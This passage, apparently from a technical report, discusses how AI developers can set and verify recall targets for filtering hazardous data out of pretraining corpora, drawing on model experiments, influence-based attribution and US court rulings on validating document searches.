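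Random sampling accounts for copies automatically. A text with 100 copies is 100 times as likely to enter the sample as a text with one, provided the developer samples the data as the model will train on it, with repeated sources counted each time they appear. Sampling can't account for how informative a document is in the same way, because nobody knows that before reading it. In the earlier example, only 4,000 of the 100,000 hazardous documents contained usable detail, and the filter had found 3,000 of them. The clean sample of 576,000 that supports a claim of 95% recall overall still leaves room for 5,158 missed documents. All of those could contain usable detail, so the same sample supports a claim of only 37% recall for the documents that matter most. Showing 95% for those would take a clean sample of about 19 million.

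The weights will often be guesses. A developer who can't defend a particular set of weights can report recall separately for each group of documents and set a higher target for the most informative group.

### Measuring the curve before choosing a target

A developer can measure its own curve by adapting the method that Shilov and colleagues used for Spanish:

1. Train several small models on the filtered corpus, adding back a known share of the hazardous documents that the filter found, such as 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 100%.
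2. Measure each model's ability in the hazardous domain or, if the models are too small to show any, their loss on text from that domain.
3. Decide how much ability is acceptable, and find the largest share that stays below it.
4. Set the recall target so that the filter misses less than this, with a margin for error.

For example, if missing 1% of the hazardous documents is acceptable but missing 5% is not, the evidence supports a recall target of 99%. The developer should add documents back both at random and in natural clusters, such as all copies of one text or everything in one language, because real misses tend to be clustered.

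The filtered corpus still contains whatever the filter missed, so even the model with nothing added back has trained on some hazardous data. If adding back 1% of the removed documents makes no difference, the model may learn very little from such documents, or it may already have learned most of what it could from the missed ones. Comparing the model with nothing added back to the one with everything added back helps to distinguish these cases. If the two perform about equally well, and both do much better than a model of that size with no knowledge of the domain, the filter has probably missed too much.

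Predicting a large model's curve from small ones is harder. Using models of up to a billion parameters, Marosi and Antal predicted fairly accurately how much filtering would delay six skills in a model with 7 billion. But such predictions could fail, because Gu and colleagues found that a small model can learn nothing from data that a larger one learns well. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

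Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they measured effectiveness relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. A larger filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still be more capable than a smaller filtered model. The relative gap can therefore falsely reassure a developer who is worried about a fixed level of ability, such as helping a novice through a dangerous procedure. The developer should set the target for the largest model it plans to train on the corpus, and measure the curve at several sizes to see whether the acceptable share of missed documents shrinks as models grow.

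## Testing the claim on the trained model

The experiments that help a developer set a recall target can also test the finished filter. The developer trains one model on the full corpus and another on the filtered corpus, then gives both the same capability evaluation. Both models should train on the same amount of text, so Chen and colleagues drew the filtered data from a larger pool to replace the removed documents.

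### What the comparison can show

If the unfiltered model passes the test and the filtered one fails, a model of that size needed the removed data to pass. This is evidence about the documents the filter removed, and only indirectly about those it missed. The filter may have left hazardous documents that are too few to teach this model much, or that are about subjects the test doesn't cover.

A test can't show the effect of filtering if the filtered and unfiltered models both fail it. Rathi and Radford gave medical exams only to their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, because their smaller models did too badly even without filtering.

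If the filtered model still passes, there are three possible explanations, and the developer can test each of them.

| Why the filtered model still passes | How to check |
|---|---|
| The filter missed hazardous documents | Search the unflagged set for the facts the model knows, remove the documents that state them, and retrain. The score should fall. |
| The model learned the capability from harmless data | Add related textbooks that experts have read and found harmless, and retrain. The score should rise. |
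| The model can pass without the knowledge | Give the model the answer options without the questions. It should still do better than chance. |

The second check has to use text that experts have read. If the developer added ordinary web pages about biology instead, some might be hazardous documents that the filter had missed, and a higher score could come from those documents or from the harmless pages.

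### How much the filters removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and tested them on biology questions in two formats. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt contains the question and four possible answers. In the fill-in format, it contains only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability, adjusted for length. Random guessing scores 25% in both. The team tried the keyword list alone and the list followed by the classifier, in the main stage of training and in a shorter last stage.

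| Filter in the main stage | Filter in the last stage | Multiple choice | Fill-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| List | List | 35.4% | 24.4% |
| List | List and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| List and classifier | List and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% |
| List and classifier | List | 36.8% | 25.2% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing on the fill-in test, but on the multiple-choice test they kept half to two-thirds of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Each test has about 1,000 questions, which gives a random error of roughly three percentage points either way, so the differences between the four filtered models mean little.

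The list alone removes many documents that the classifier would have cleared. Keeping those documents made no clear difference, so removing them probably doesn't explain the drop in scores, and keeping them doesn't explain the score that remained.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, filtering reduced multiple-choice accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the model's margin over random guessing fell from 8.7 to 5.8 percentage points. Two-thirds of the margin remained, which is close to the multiple-choice result for the least effective of O'Brien and colleagues' filters. A fill-in test might have shown a larger reduction here too. But the unfiltered model scored so little above chance that the experiment is weak evidence of how the filter would work for a stronger model.

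A recent comparison used a far more capable model. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cybersecurity data when it developed Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without this precaution. The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the model still passed most of the test.

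The high remaining score could have causes other than security data that Moonshot's filter missed. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company removed security data from two later stages of training, and Kimi's launch post describes the model as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3. The model could therefore have retained what it learned about security before those stages. Moonshot also kept general programming data, and a model that understands code well may be able to find flaws in it without having read any text about hacking. To separate these explanations, the company would have to filter the earlier data as well and retrain from the beginning.

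### Why the test format changes the verdict

Multiple-choice tests often reward good guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of their test. They also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models scored 55%, 51% and 50%. The team then removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving the 868 in the screened test.

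Screening didn't remove all the guessable questions. The published scores imply that the same three models would still get between 27% and 34% of the screened questions right without reading them. The filtered models scored 34% to 37%, not far above that, so guessing could account for much of their remaining lead over 25%. The near-chance results on the fill-in test also support this explanation. But a small model may be worse at guessing than those three, so a developer should measure the guessing rate on its own filtered model.

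How well a model guesses can also depend on its knowledge of the subject. On the 405 questions the team removed, the unfiltered model scored 73% and two filtered models scored 49% and 57%. Knowing some biology probably makes it easier to rule out implausible answers. A developer therefore can't subtract the same guessing rate from every model's score.

A filter might also remove exam-style text, leaving the model bad at exams rather than ignorant of the subject. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues further trained an unfiltered and a filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, which they had first screened with the keyword list. Both models improved by about two percentage points and the gap between them stayed at roughly ten points, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's lower score.

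A multiple-choice test can also make filtering look more effective than it was. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on document-filtered data and models trained on token-filtered data both scored near chance on two medical exams. They also asked the models common health questions and had another model judge the written answers. On these questions, token filtering made correct answers at least ten times rarer, while document filtering had a noticeably smaller effect. The exams were probably too hard to detect the simpler medical knowledge that remained. A developer should therefore include easy questions and written answers as well as expert-level multiple choice.

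### What the questions leave out

Developers usually test a model for hazardous knowledge with proxy questions about related but harmless material. O'Brien and colleagues note that their test covers factual knowledge, and that a real biological threat might also require abilities such as interpreting images or using software tools. A model could know the facts but be unable to help with a practical task, or it could lack many of the facts and still help someone who supplies them.

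For the second case, the team wrote 1,000 more questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract containing the answer. Filtering had removed facts, but the models could still understand and use them when the prompt supplied them. A developer whose model will be able to search the web should test it with search on, and should not present a low score without search as evidence about the whole system.

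The choice of questions may also favour the filter. The team drew its keywords from expert-labelled papers, which belong to a collection that also includes papers used to write the test questions. The filter was therefore probably good at removing the knowledge the test covered. It may have been worse at removing hazardous biology from other sources, and the test would not show this. A developer can reduce the problem by having a separate group write new questions based on the definition of "hazardous", without seeing the keywords or the filter's training data.

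### How quickly a model relearns

A model can fail a test because it never learned the material or because later training suppressed what it learned. Further training helps distinguish these cases. If the knowledge comes back after a little training, much of it was probably still in the model, whereas a model that improves slowly is more likely to be learning the material for the first time.

Rathi and Radford compared filtering with an unlearning method, which trains a finished model to lose knowledge it already has. Before any further training, the unlearned model was much worse at predicting medical text than the filtered ones, so a single test would have suggested that it knew the least. But to catch up with the unfiltered model, the 1.8-billion-parameter unlearned model needed to train on only about a thirteenth as much medical text as the most thoroughly filtered model, and about two-thirds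 as much as the document-filtered one.

O'Brien and colleagues also trained their models further on ordinary encyclopaedia articles, a convenient check because it requires no hazardous text. The filtered models' scores on the biology test did not improve, whereas a method that suppressed knowledge after training quickly stopped working. In a harder test, even after training on 305 million tokens of papers about the target topics, the filtered models still did worse than the unfiltered model.

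Glarou and Jaggi found that a filtered model needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to catch up, but they measured how well the model predicted similar papers, which improves as soon as it picks up their style and vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues measured whether the model could answer questions, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Relearning times are comparable only when the models, the text and the measure are the same.

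Slow relearning is good evidence that a model lacks the hazardous knowledge, but it doesn't measure the filter's recall. A model that knows ordinary biology well may learn the hazardous part quickly even if the filter missed nothing. The developer can roughly calibrate the test by retraining models with known shares of the removed documents added back. If a model with 1% added back relearns much faster than the filtered model, the test can detect a miss of about that size.

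### Tracing an answer back to its documents

If a filtered model still gives correct answers, the developer will want to know which documents taught it. Data attribution tries to find them by estimating how the model's output would change if a given document had not been in the training data. The direct way is to remove the document and retrain, but no one can do this for hundreds of millions of documents. Influence functions approximate the result from a single trained model:

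influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(d)

Here g is the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on the text. H describes how the slope of the training error changes as the parameters change, and its inverse corrects for some parameters being more sensitive than others. A document has a high influence on an answer if training on it moves the parameters in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

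Even this approximation requires a lot of computation and memory. Computing a gradient for every document takes roughly as much computation as training on the whole corpus once, while O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of their training computation. Each uncompressed gradient also contains one number for every model parameter. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) calls the computing and memory requirements of such methods prohibitive.

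Researchers therefore compress the gradients, simplify H and score only part of the corpus. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) scored samples of about 5 million sentences. In the running example, a random sample of 5 million unflagged documents would contain only about ten of the 2,000 hazardous documents that the filter missed. A developer would first have to narrow the search, for example to documents that share words with the model's answer.

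An early method for finding bad training data this way came from Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*. They altered some training images so that an image classifier made particular mistakes, then tried to find the altered images from a single mistake:

1. Calculate each training image's influence on the mistake.
2. Change the label of the misclassified picture at random and blur, rotate or recolour it, then calculate the influences again. Repeat this with many different changes.
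3. Flag the training images whose influence drops sharply almost every time.
4. Remove them and retrain, or use another method to remove their effect.

This worked better than the other detection methods in the comparison, including ordinary influence functions, which found few of the altered images. But the task was much easier than finding missed hazardous documents. In one test, 125 of 50,000 images were altered, which is more than a thousand times the share of hazardous documents in the running example's unflagged set. The altered images also shared an artificial pattern, unlike hazardous documents.

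Sindlinger and colleagues used a related idea on language models. They compared each sentence's influence on a correct answer with its influence on an incorrect one that differed only in the fact or grammatical rule they were studying. This should cancel out the influence of sentences that merely share the question's topic or style. They trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained each fact or rule, to find out where the models had learned it. The sentences that the influence functions ranked highly were relevant on average, but did not always contain the fact or rule. The share that did depended on the method, the size of the model and what they were looking for.

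Results for larger models are a reason for caution. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. They also cite a comparison in which a standard word-matching search found documents that state a fact better than an influence method did. Word matching takes much less computation, so a developer should try it first. However, like a keyword filter, it may miss documents that use unexpected vocabulary.

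Influence estimates can also miss duplicated text. If a text appears 100 times in the corpus, removing one copy barely changes the model, so each copy may have a low influence even though the copies together taught the model the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) confirms that redundancy makes attribution less accurate. The developer should therefore group near-identical documents and estimate the influence of each group.

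### Checking a ranking by retraining

An influence ranking is only a prediction about what would happen without certain documents. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that, in language models, such predictions can correspond only weakly to the real effect of removing data. A developer can check a ranking as follows:

1. Remove the top-ranked documents, say 10,000 of them, and retrain.
2. Train a second model without 10,000 random documents, and a third without the 10,000 that a word-matching search ranks highest.
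3. Repeat each run from several random starting points, because chance alone can change a model's answers.
4. Compare the scores on questions that the developer did not use to make the ranking.

If the score falls clearly more without the top-ranked documents than without the other two groups, the ranking has found data that contributed to the capability. If it doesn't fall, the ranking may be wrong, or other documents may contain the same information. This check is practical with small models. One training run by O'Brien and colleagues took about 15,600 GPU hours (five days on 128 GPUs), so nine runs at that size would take about 140,000 GPU hours.

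A developer can also test the attribution method in advance with invented facts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* does this in its benchmark, where a model can learn each fact only from the documents that state it. If a method can't find those documents, the developer has little reason to trust it on real data.

After the retraining check, assessors should label the top-ranked documents blind. Any that meet the definition of hazardous are documents the filter missed, and the developer can use them to improve the filter. They don't provide a new estimate of recall, because they are not a random sample of the missed documents.

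Many of the top-ranked documents will probably look harmless, and some may rank highly only because they resemble the question. Sindlinger and colleagues cite early work on large models in which influence reflected similar wording more than similar meaning. They also cite a later finding that the usual measure tends to pick out documents about general concepts in the question. For a biology exam, these documents might be quizzes on other subjects or introductions to cell biology.

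Some harmless-looking documents may contribute to a hazardous capability. A statistics textbook can help a model interpret an experiment, and a chemistry course can help it understand a technical term in a hazardous document. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that some data contribute to an unwanted capability without containing the knowledge their classifier looks for. Removing all such data would remove much of ordinary science. If these documents don't meet the definition of hazardous data, leaving them in the corpus doesn't lower recall, but it may leave the model more capable than the developer wants.

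### Facts that no document states

A model can also infer a fact that no document states, as the coin-flip experiment described at the start shows. In another experiment in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model on the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, and it used this to answer other questions about the city.

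Other experiments found something similar in ordinary training data. Sindlinger and colleagues report that models trained by Christoph and colleagues (2025) answered some questions correctly even though the two names in the fact never appeared together in a matched passage. Christoph and colleagues attribute this partly to related facts and partly to some answers being likely anyway. Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed every example they could find of an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", and their models still learned it from similar constructions. Marosi and Antal's chess models kept a little of a skill after losing all direct training signal for it.

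Results have been mixed. Oba and colleagues (2024) added invented words to the training data and found that models learned a grammatical rule for these words from direct examples but not from indirect evidence. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that related word patterns left in the data may have slightly raised scores in some of the other experiments without the models learning the rule. The same doubt applies to filtering hazardous data, because it is hard to prove that a filter has removed every direct statement of a fact.

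Inferring a city or a grammatical rule is also much simpler than working out a long technical procedure, where one wrong detail can make the result useless. The fill-in scores of O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their 6.9-billion-parameter models inferred little of the specialised biology in the test from the rest of the corpus. But these models were small, and the test required only short answers. A stronger model can reason through a problem when asked, using general science that no filter was meant to remove. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes a filter.

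Even perfect recall would not prove that a model lacks a hazardous capability. The developer has to test each new model it trains on the corpus, because a model that reasons better may work out things from the same documents that an earlier model could not.

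## What courts have required parties to sample and report

Tests of the trained model can't establish how many hazardous documents a filter found, so the developer has to sample documents. It normally decides which ones to sample and which figures to publish, and could therefore choose a check that is likely to find little. A US judge described the same temptation in the *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information*, a 2018 ruling in a lawsuit by the city of Rockford, Illinois. The judge wrote that lawyers may have a way to find out what a search missed but would sometimes rather not know because the answer can be bad.

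In US lawsuits, the party that searches its files usually chooses the method. If the opponent objects that the planned check would hide missed documents, a judge settles the dispute, sometimes with help from a court-appointed expert called a special master. These rulings don't bind other courts, and judges don't always agree. But judges give reasons for accepting or rejecting a particular sample, and many of those reasons also apply to a filter.

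### The Broiler Chicken protocol

Several later cases have borrowed a design from In re Broiler Chicken, an antitrust case about chicken producers. The judge, Gilbert (2018), in *Order Regarding Search Methodology for Electronically Stored Information*, laid down the sample sizes, the labelling procedure and the formula in advance. The special master was Maura Grossman, Cormack's co-author. The check has four steps:

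1. Divide the documents into those the review identified as relevant, those a person read and marked as irrelevant, and those nobody read because the software had ruled them out.
2. Draw 500 documents at random from the first group, 500 from the second and 2,000 from the third.
3. Shuffle all 3,000 together, hide where each came from and how anyone labelled it before, and have a lawyer who knows the case label them again.
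4. Scale up the lawyer's counts to the size of each group and calculate recall.

estimated recall = relevant documents found / (found + wrongly rejected by a reviewer + never read)

The table applies this to an invented collection of a million documents.

| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated total relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
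| Read and marked irrelevant | 200,000 | 500 | 25 | 10,000 |
| Never read | 700,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 14,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 / 114,000, or 79%. The order doesn't require a confidence interval, which here would run from about 75% to 83%. The same check applies to a party that uses no software and has people read every document. There are then only two groups, and the party samples 2,500 of the documents its reviewers rejected.

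The searching party then gives its opponent a table of all 3,000 documents, showing the group each came from and the lawyer's label. It also hands over any relevant documents in the sample that it had not already produced, unless they are legally protected. The opponent can therefore see how many documents the search missed and what kind. If the rejected and unread groups still contain a substantial number of relevant documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues the review and repeats the check as needed.

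Under the order, recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review but doesn't prove that the review was adequate, and somewhat lower recall doesn't prove that it was inadequate. One reason for this tolerance is probably that lawyers disagree about which documents are relevant, so even an excellent search will appear to miss some when a different lawyer labels the sample.

Eight years later, the parties in an antitrust case against the company Zelis and several health insurers were still using this design. Their *Joint Progress Report* (2026) asked the court to approve samples of 400, 400 and 1,200 documents, with the same blind labelling and formula, and added a minimum recall of 70%. A party that falls short must review more documents and repeat the sampling, but the protocol doesn't correct for the extra chance of passing by luck with each new test.

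A developer with a two-step filter can use similar groups: documents the filter removed, documents the classifier cleared after a keyword match, and documents that matched too few keywords to reach the classifier. Sampling each group separately shows which step misses hazardous documents. But the sample sizes suit collections where at least a few percent of documents are relevant. In the running example, finding no hazardous documents in a sample of 2,000 unflagged documents would support a claim of only about 6% recall.

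### Documents left out before the search

The Broiler Chicken check covers only the documents left after keyword culling, and assumes the parties have already shown that this collection is adequate. In re Diisocyanates, a case about an alleged conspiracy to restrict the supply of chemicals used in polyurethane foam, shows what can go wrong when they haven't.

The defendants had collected more than 10 million documents. They planned to discard those that matched no search terms, have software rank the rest, and review from the top until they had found an estimated 70% of the relevant documents in that remainder. They would then check the result with an elusion sample of the unread documents. The plaintiffs wanted a blind sample of 5,000 documents: 500 marked as relevant in the review, and 1,500 each from those reviewers had rejected, those the software had ruled out, and those the search terms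 had excluded.

In *Report and Recommendation*, the special master, Francis (2021), advised the court to reject both sides' motions. Francis found it plainly unreasonable to measure recall for the software step alone. Grossman, now the plaintiffs' expert, gave an example in which the search terms keep 70% of the relevant documents and the software-aided review finds 70% of those. The defendant would report 70% recall after finding only 49% of the relevant documents.

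The defendants also couldn't show that their search terms were reasonable. Their terms matched between 29% and 55% of the documents, depending on the company, while the plaintiffs' terms matched between 67% and 87%. The defendants objected to the cost of the broader list but hadn't tested how many relevant documents their own list would miss. They had tried it only on documents already produced for a government investigation. Francis ruled that results from documents already selected as relevant don't apply to the whole collection. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword test had a similar weakness, because its web documents all came from those the keyword list had flagged.

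Francis added that precision mattered less than recall at this stage, because the search terms only decided which documents the software would rank. The defendants wanted the phrase "in person" to count only if the document also named a competitor. But an employee arranging a meeting with a competitor might just as easily write that it was with "Joe", and the software would then never rank the message. A keyword list that feeds a classifier should likewise be broad, since extra matches mainly add computing time.

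In re Class Action Settlement Administration, a case in Washington, D.C. about alleged kickbacks to companies that administer settlements, raised the question of when to check the excluded documents. eDiscovery Today's *Court Agrees with Plaintiffs on Most Disputed Items* (2026) quotes Judge John Bates's July 2026 ruling that without validation "discovery would be a black box". The plaintiffs then asked for "three-strata validation", which means sampling the documents marked irrelevant, those marked relevant, and those excluded before the review began.

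Judge Bates refused the second and third samples in August. Bates reasoned, as Berman quotes in *A Request for “Three-Strata Validation” Was Denied*, that sampling the excluded documents again near the end of the review would be duplicative because the parties had already agreed to sample them before it. The plaintiffs argued that the first check would test the search terms, while the second would test whether the whole process had produced a complete result. Bates replied that the reviewers' later work could not affect documents they had never received. Bates acknowledged that courts are split on this, and waived the second check only for parties that carry out the first.

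The two rulings are compatible if the party reports both recall figures, because an outsider can then multiply them. If a developer samples the documents that its keyword list excluded, then changes the definition of hazardous or adds new data, it needs to sample the excluded documents again for the check to stay valid.

In re Insulin Pricing concerned a different kind of exclusion. Express Scripts, which manages prescription drug benefits, proposed an elusion sample that left out documents its staff had put through quality control. The plaintiffs wanted samples drawn from all the documents the software had been used on. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), Judge Rukhsanah Singh sided with the plaintiffs and ordered the Broiler Chicken method. Exterro's *Court Clarifies Flexibility and Transparency in TAR Protocol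 Disputes* quotes the judge's concern that the company's plan would lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations". The equivalent for a training data filter would be to exclude from sampling any documents that staff had inspected and put back into the training data. Later samples could then not find a hazardous document that staff had wrongly cleared.

When a party to a lawsuit excludes documents from its search, any relevant ones count as missed because the party doesn't hand them over. But in a training pipeline, a web page that a spam filter discards never reaches the model, so the developer doesn't need to sample it. The risk comes from documents that skip the hazardous-data filter and still go into training, which might include documents from a trusted source, a dataset added for a later stage of training, or files that the filter can't read. If the developer in the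 running example adds 50 million unfiltered documents, and one in 10,000 is hazardous, the number missed rises from 2,000 to 7,000 and recall falls from 98% to 93%.

The Zelis protocol covers files that the software can't handle, such as scans without readable text, recordings, and documents with far too much or too little text. The searching party must tell its opponent which types it has excluded, and either review those files by hand or give notice that it considers them unsuitable for review. A developer usually has too many such files to read, but it can list them and sample them as a separate group.

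### Reviewers' errors and false positives

In Diisocyanates, only the plaintiffs' recall formula counted relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected. Francis agreed that reviewers often make mistakes and that ignoring those mistakes inflates recall. He still declined to impose the plaintiffs' formula, because courts had generally not required it and because it is too late to correct the reviewers by the time recall is calculated. He thought it better to monitor reviewers during the review and, if the formula leaves out their mistakes, to set a slightly higher recall target, such as 72% or 75% instead of 70%.

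An adjustment of two to five points may be far too small. In the invented collection above, the defendants' formula would count all 100,000 documents marked relevant as correct and only the 14,000 unread ones as missed, giving a recall of 88% instead of 79%. O'Halloran and colleagues found even larger gaps for most requests in a real lawsuit. The Broiler Chicken formula, which Singh ordered in 2025, includes reviewers' errors, so Francis's view has not prevailed everywhere. The argument that it is too late to correct mistakes doesn't apply to a filter if the developer checks it before training begins. If a sample shows that staff or a classifier cleared hazardous documents, the developer can review the whole group again.

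Bates refused the sample of documents marked relevant because it could reveal only false positives, not missing documents, and a party is allowed to hand over irrelevant documents. Leaving out that sample would make little difference in the invented collection, because nine in ten of the documents marked relevant really were. If the party counted all 100,000 of them as relevant and estimated 24,000 missed, recall would be 81% instead of 79%.

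If a filter has 1% precision, counting every flagged document as hazardous makes the recall estimate meaningless. In the blind-spot version of the running example, the developer would report 98% recall when the true figure is 33%. So anyone who wants to claim a particular recall has to sample the flagged set too.

Bates's reasoning does apply if the developer instead claims that no more than 5,158 hazardous documents remain in the training data. That claim concerns only the unflagged documents, so a sample of 576,000 of them that contains no hazardous documents supports it. Any harmless documents the filter removed are a loss of usable training data, but they don't affect the claim. The number of hazardous documents remaining may also be the more useful figure when a model can learn a fact from a fixed number of documents.

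### Recall or elusion, and how certain

In Tremblay v. OpenAI, a copyright case brought by authors, the parties disagreed about whether to validate searches by recall or by elusion, and about how large the sample should be. The plaintiffs wanted a confidence level of 98% with a margin of error of two percentage points, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of five. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms require a sample of about 3,400 documents and OpenAI's about 385.

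In July 2024, Judge Robert Illman required each party to disclose how it would validate its searches and how it had chosen its confidence level, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley. Each party also had to disclose its "end-to-end recall", the share of relevant documents in the whole collection that its method had identified. Its opponent could make reasonable requests for more information about the validation. Each party had to disclose its search terms, but its opponent had no say in writing them, because Illman expected the opponent's involvement to cause too many delays and disputes.

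Requiring end-to-end recall largely removes the need to choose between recall and elusion. A party can still use an elusion sample, but must combine it with the number of relevant documents found and account for those lost at earlier steps. The requirement also prevents a party from reporting only its best step, as the defendants in Diisocyanates had planned to do.

The two confidence levels mean little unless the reader knows whether the margin of error applies to elusion or to recall. A developer that reports "95% confidence, plus or minus 5%" should therefore state which measure the margin applies to and how many hazardous documents the sample contained.

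Courts have been cautious about setting a recall target in advance. The plaintiffs in Insulin Pricing wanted a target of 70% to 80%, or higher. Express Scripts agreed to aim for a reasonable and proportional rate of "70 or higher", but objected to a binding figure that did not apply equally to the other side. Singh accepted this position as reasonable at that stage, and left the parties to discuss the final figure together with the quality of what the search had missed. In a separate case, the US Federal Trade Commission asked for Uber's target to be raised from 75% to 85%. eDiscovery Today's *Random Sample of Training Documents Granted by Court* (2026) reports that the judge refused.

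A developer shouldn't borrow these targets. A party can often prove its case with most of the relevant documents, especially if the missing ones repeat what it already has. In the running example, a filter with 70% recall would leave 30,000 hazardous documents in the training data, and repeated copies make it easier for the model to learn their contents.

### Stopping rules that judges would not impose

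The plaintiffs in both Diisocyanates and Insulin Pricing wanted a numerical test for when a review could stop. In Diisocyanates, the review could stop only if the last two batches contained no more than 5% to 10% relevant documents, and none of those documents was new in substance or more than marginally relevant. In Insulin Pricing, the review would pause for validation once consecutive batches of the highest-ranked documents contained 10% or fewer relevant ones.

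Neither proposal succeeded. Francis called rigid criteria arbitrary, because it might be reasonable to stop even if more than 10% of the documents in the last batches were relevant, as long as the relevant ones were all unimportant invoices. Singh thought it better to choose the stopping point during the review, when the company could see how the work was going.

But Francis also criticised the defendants in Diisocyanates for ignoring what the last batches contained. Their plan relied on an estimate of the total, which Francis illustrated with a collection of 100,000 documents:

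1. A random sample of 2,400 documents contains 72 relevant ones, or 3%, so the collection should hold about 3,000.
2. Reviewers pause when they have found 2,100, which is 70% of 3,000.
3. By then they have read 70,000 documents. A sample of the other 30,000 shows that 5% are relevant, or about 1,500.
4. Recall is 2,100 / 3,600, or 58%, so the review has to continue.

The first estimate was too uncertain to justify stopping the review. A sample with 72 relevant documents is consistent with a total of about 2,300 to 3,800, so recall at the pause could have been between 55% and 90%. Francis therefore considered it unreasonable to rely only on recall and elusion. The software also puts the most promising documents at the top of each new batch, so if the last batches contain important evidence, the next one may too.

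Parties can still agree to a numerical rule. Under the Zelis protocol, the review can't stop until no more than 10% to 15% of the documents in the last three or four batches are relevant, and those batches must total at least 1,000 documents. The searching party also has to hand over the relevant documents from the last two batches, so that its opponent can judge whether any relevant documents not yet found are likely to matter.

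A 10% stopping threshold would end a search for hazardous data too early. In the running example, it would stop the search after the first round, when fewer than 4% of flagged documents were hazardous. Reading what each round finds is more helpful. If the 1,500 hazardous documents found in round 4 are near-copies of documents from earlier rounds, lowering the flagging threshold further will probably add little. If they contain usable detail that no earlier round found, the developer should keep searching.

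### Who may check the labels

The party that carries out the search normally decides which documents are relevant. In June 2025, a court made an exception for Uber in a case brought by passengers who alleged sexual assault. The plaintiffs had to produce information from their social media accounts, and their lawyers decided which posts were relevant. Favro reports in *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* that the court let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' activity, see which items the lawyers had marked as relevant, and negotiate over any it disputed. The court acknowledged that this departed from normal practice, but allowed it because the relevance of a social media post can be subjective.

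Whether a dual-use document is hazardous can be just as subjective, and the developer benefits when fewer documents count as hazardous. An outside assessor can check these judgments without reading the whole sample. If experts read only the 640 or so documents that a language model has marked, as in the earlier example, the assessor could read the same documents without seeing the experts' decisions. This would catch hazardous documents that the experts wrongly dismissed, but not those that the model failed to mark.

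Uber itself faced a similar request in the Federal Trade Commission's case. In July 2026, the judge ordered it to produce a random sample of 300 documents that its reviewers had marked as irrelevant when they first trained the software. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* explains that the sample would help show how Uber had trained the software, and that courts have disagreed about this kind of disclosure. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a judge in another 2026 case refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates.

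If a hazardous document is labelled harmless in the classifier's training data, the classifier learns to clear similar documents. If 1% of the "harmless" examples were really hazardous, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reviewing such a sample takes little work and helps check how the developer built the filter, but it doesn't measure recall.

The parties in Insulin Pricing also argued about whether the opponent should learn which group each missed document came from. The Broiler Chicken order required this, but Singh considered it premature because the review had not yet begun. The Zelis protocol lets the searching party withhold whether a reviewer rejected a missed document or nobody read it, although the party must disclose the figures behind the recall estimate. Opponents can then check the arithmetic but can't tell which documents the reviewers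 got wrong. A developer has good reason to record the group for every missed document, because the fix is to add search terms if the keyword list left the document out, and to lower the threshold or add training examples if the classifier cleared it.

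## How courts judge whether a search was adequate

After the parties have sampled and reported, a judge may still have to decide whether the search was good enough. US federal courts do not require a minimum recall. They ask whether the searching party made a reasonable effort for a case of that size and importance.

### Reasonable effort, not perfection

*Winfield v. City of New York* (Parker, 2017) sets out the two rules that matter most. One is Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which requires a lawyer to sign each response to a request for documents. The signature certifies that the response is complete and correct to the best of the lawyer's knowledge after a "reasonable inquiry". A lawyer who searched reasonably but missed some documents has therefore not broken the rule.

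Rule 26(b) limits what the opponent can demand to what is proportional to the needs of the case. The judge weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the likely benefit.

Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, applied these rules to review software in Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe (2012), the first US opinion to approve technology-assisted review. The collection held more than three million e-mails, too many for people to read at a reasonable cost. Peck accepted the software on condition that the lawyers used a sound process with quality control, and wrote that the rules "do not require perfection". The defendant had offered to show its opponent the documents it used to train the software, including the irrelevant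 ones. Peck praised this openness, but Bauer (2018) stresses that he only recommended it.

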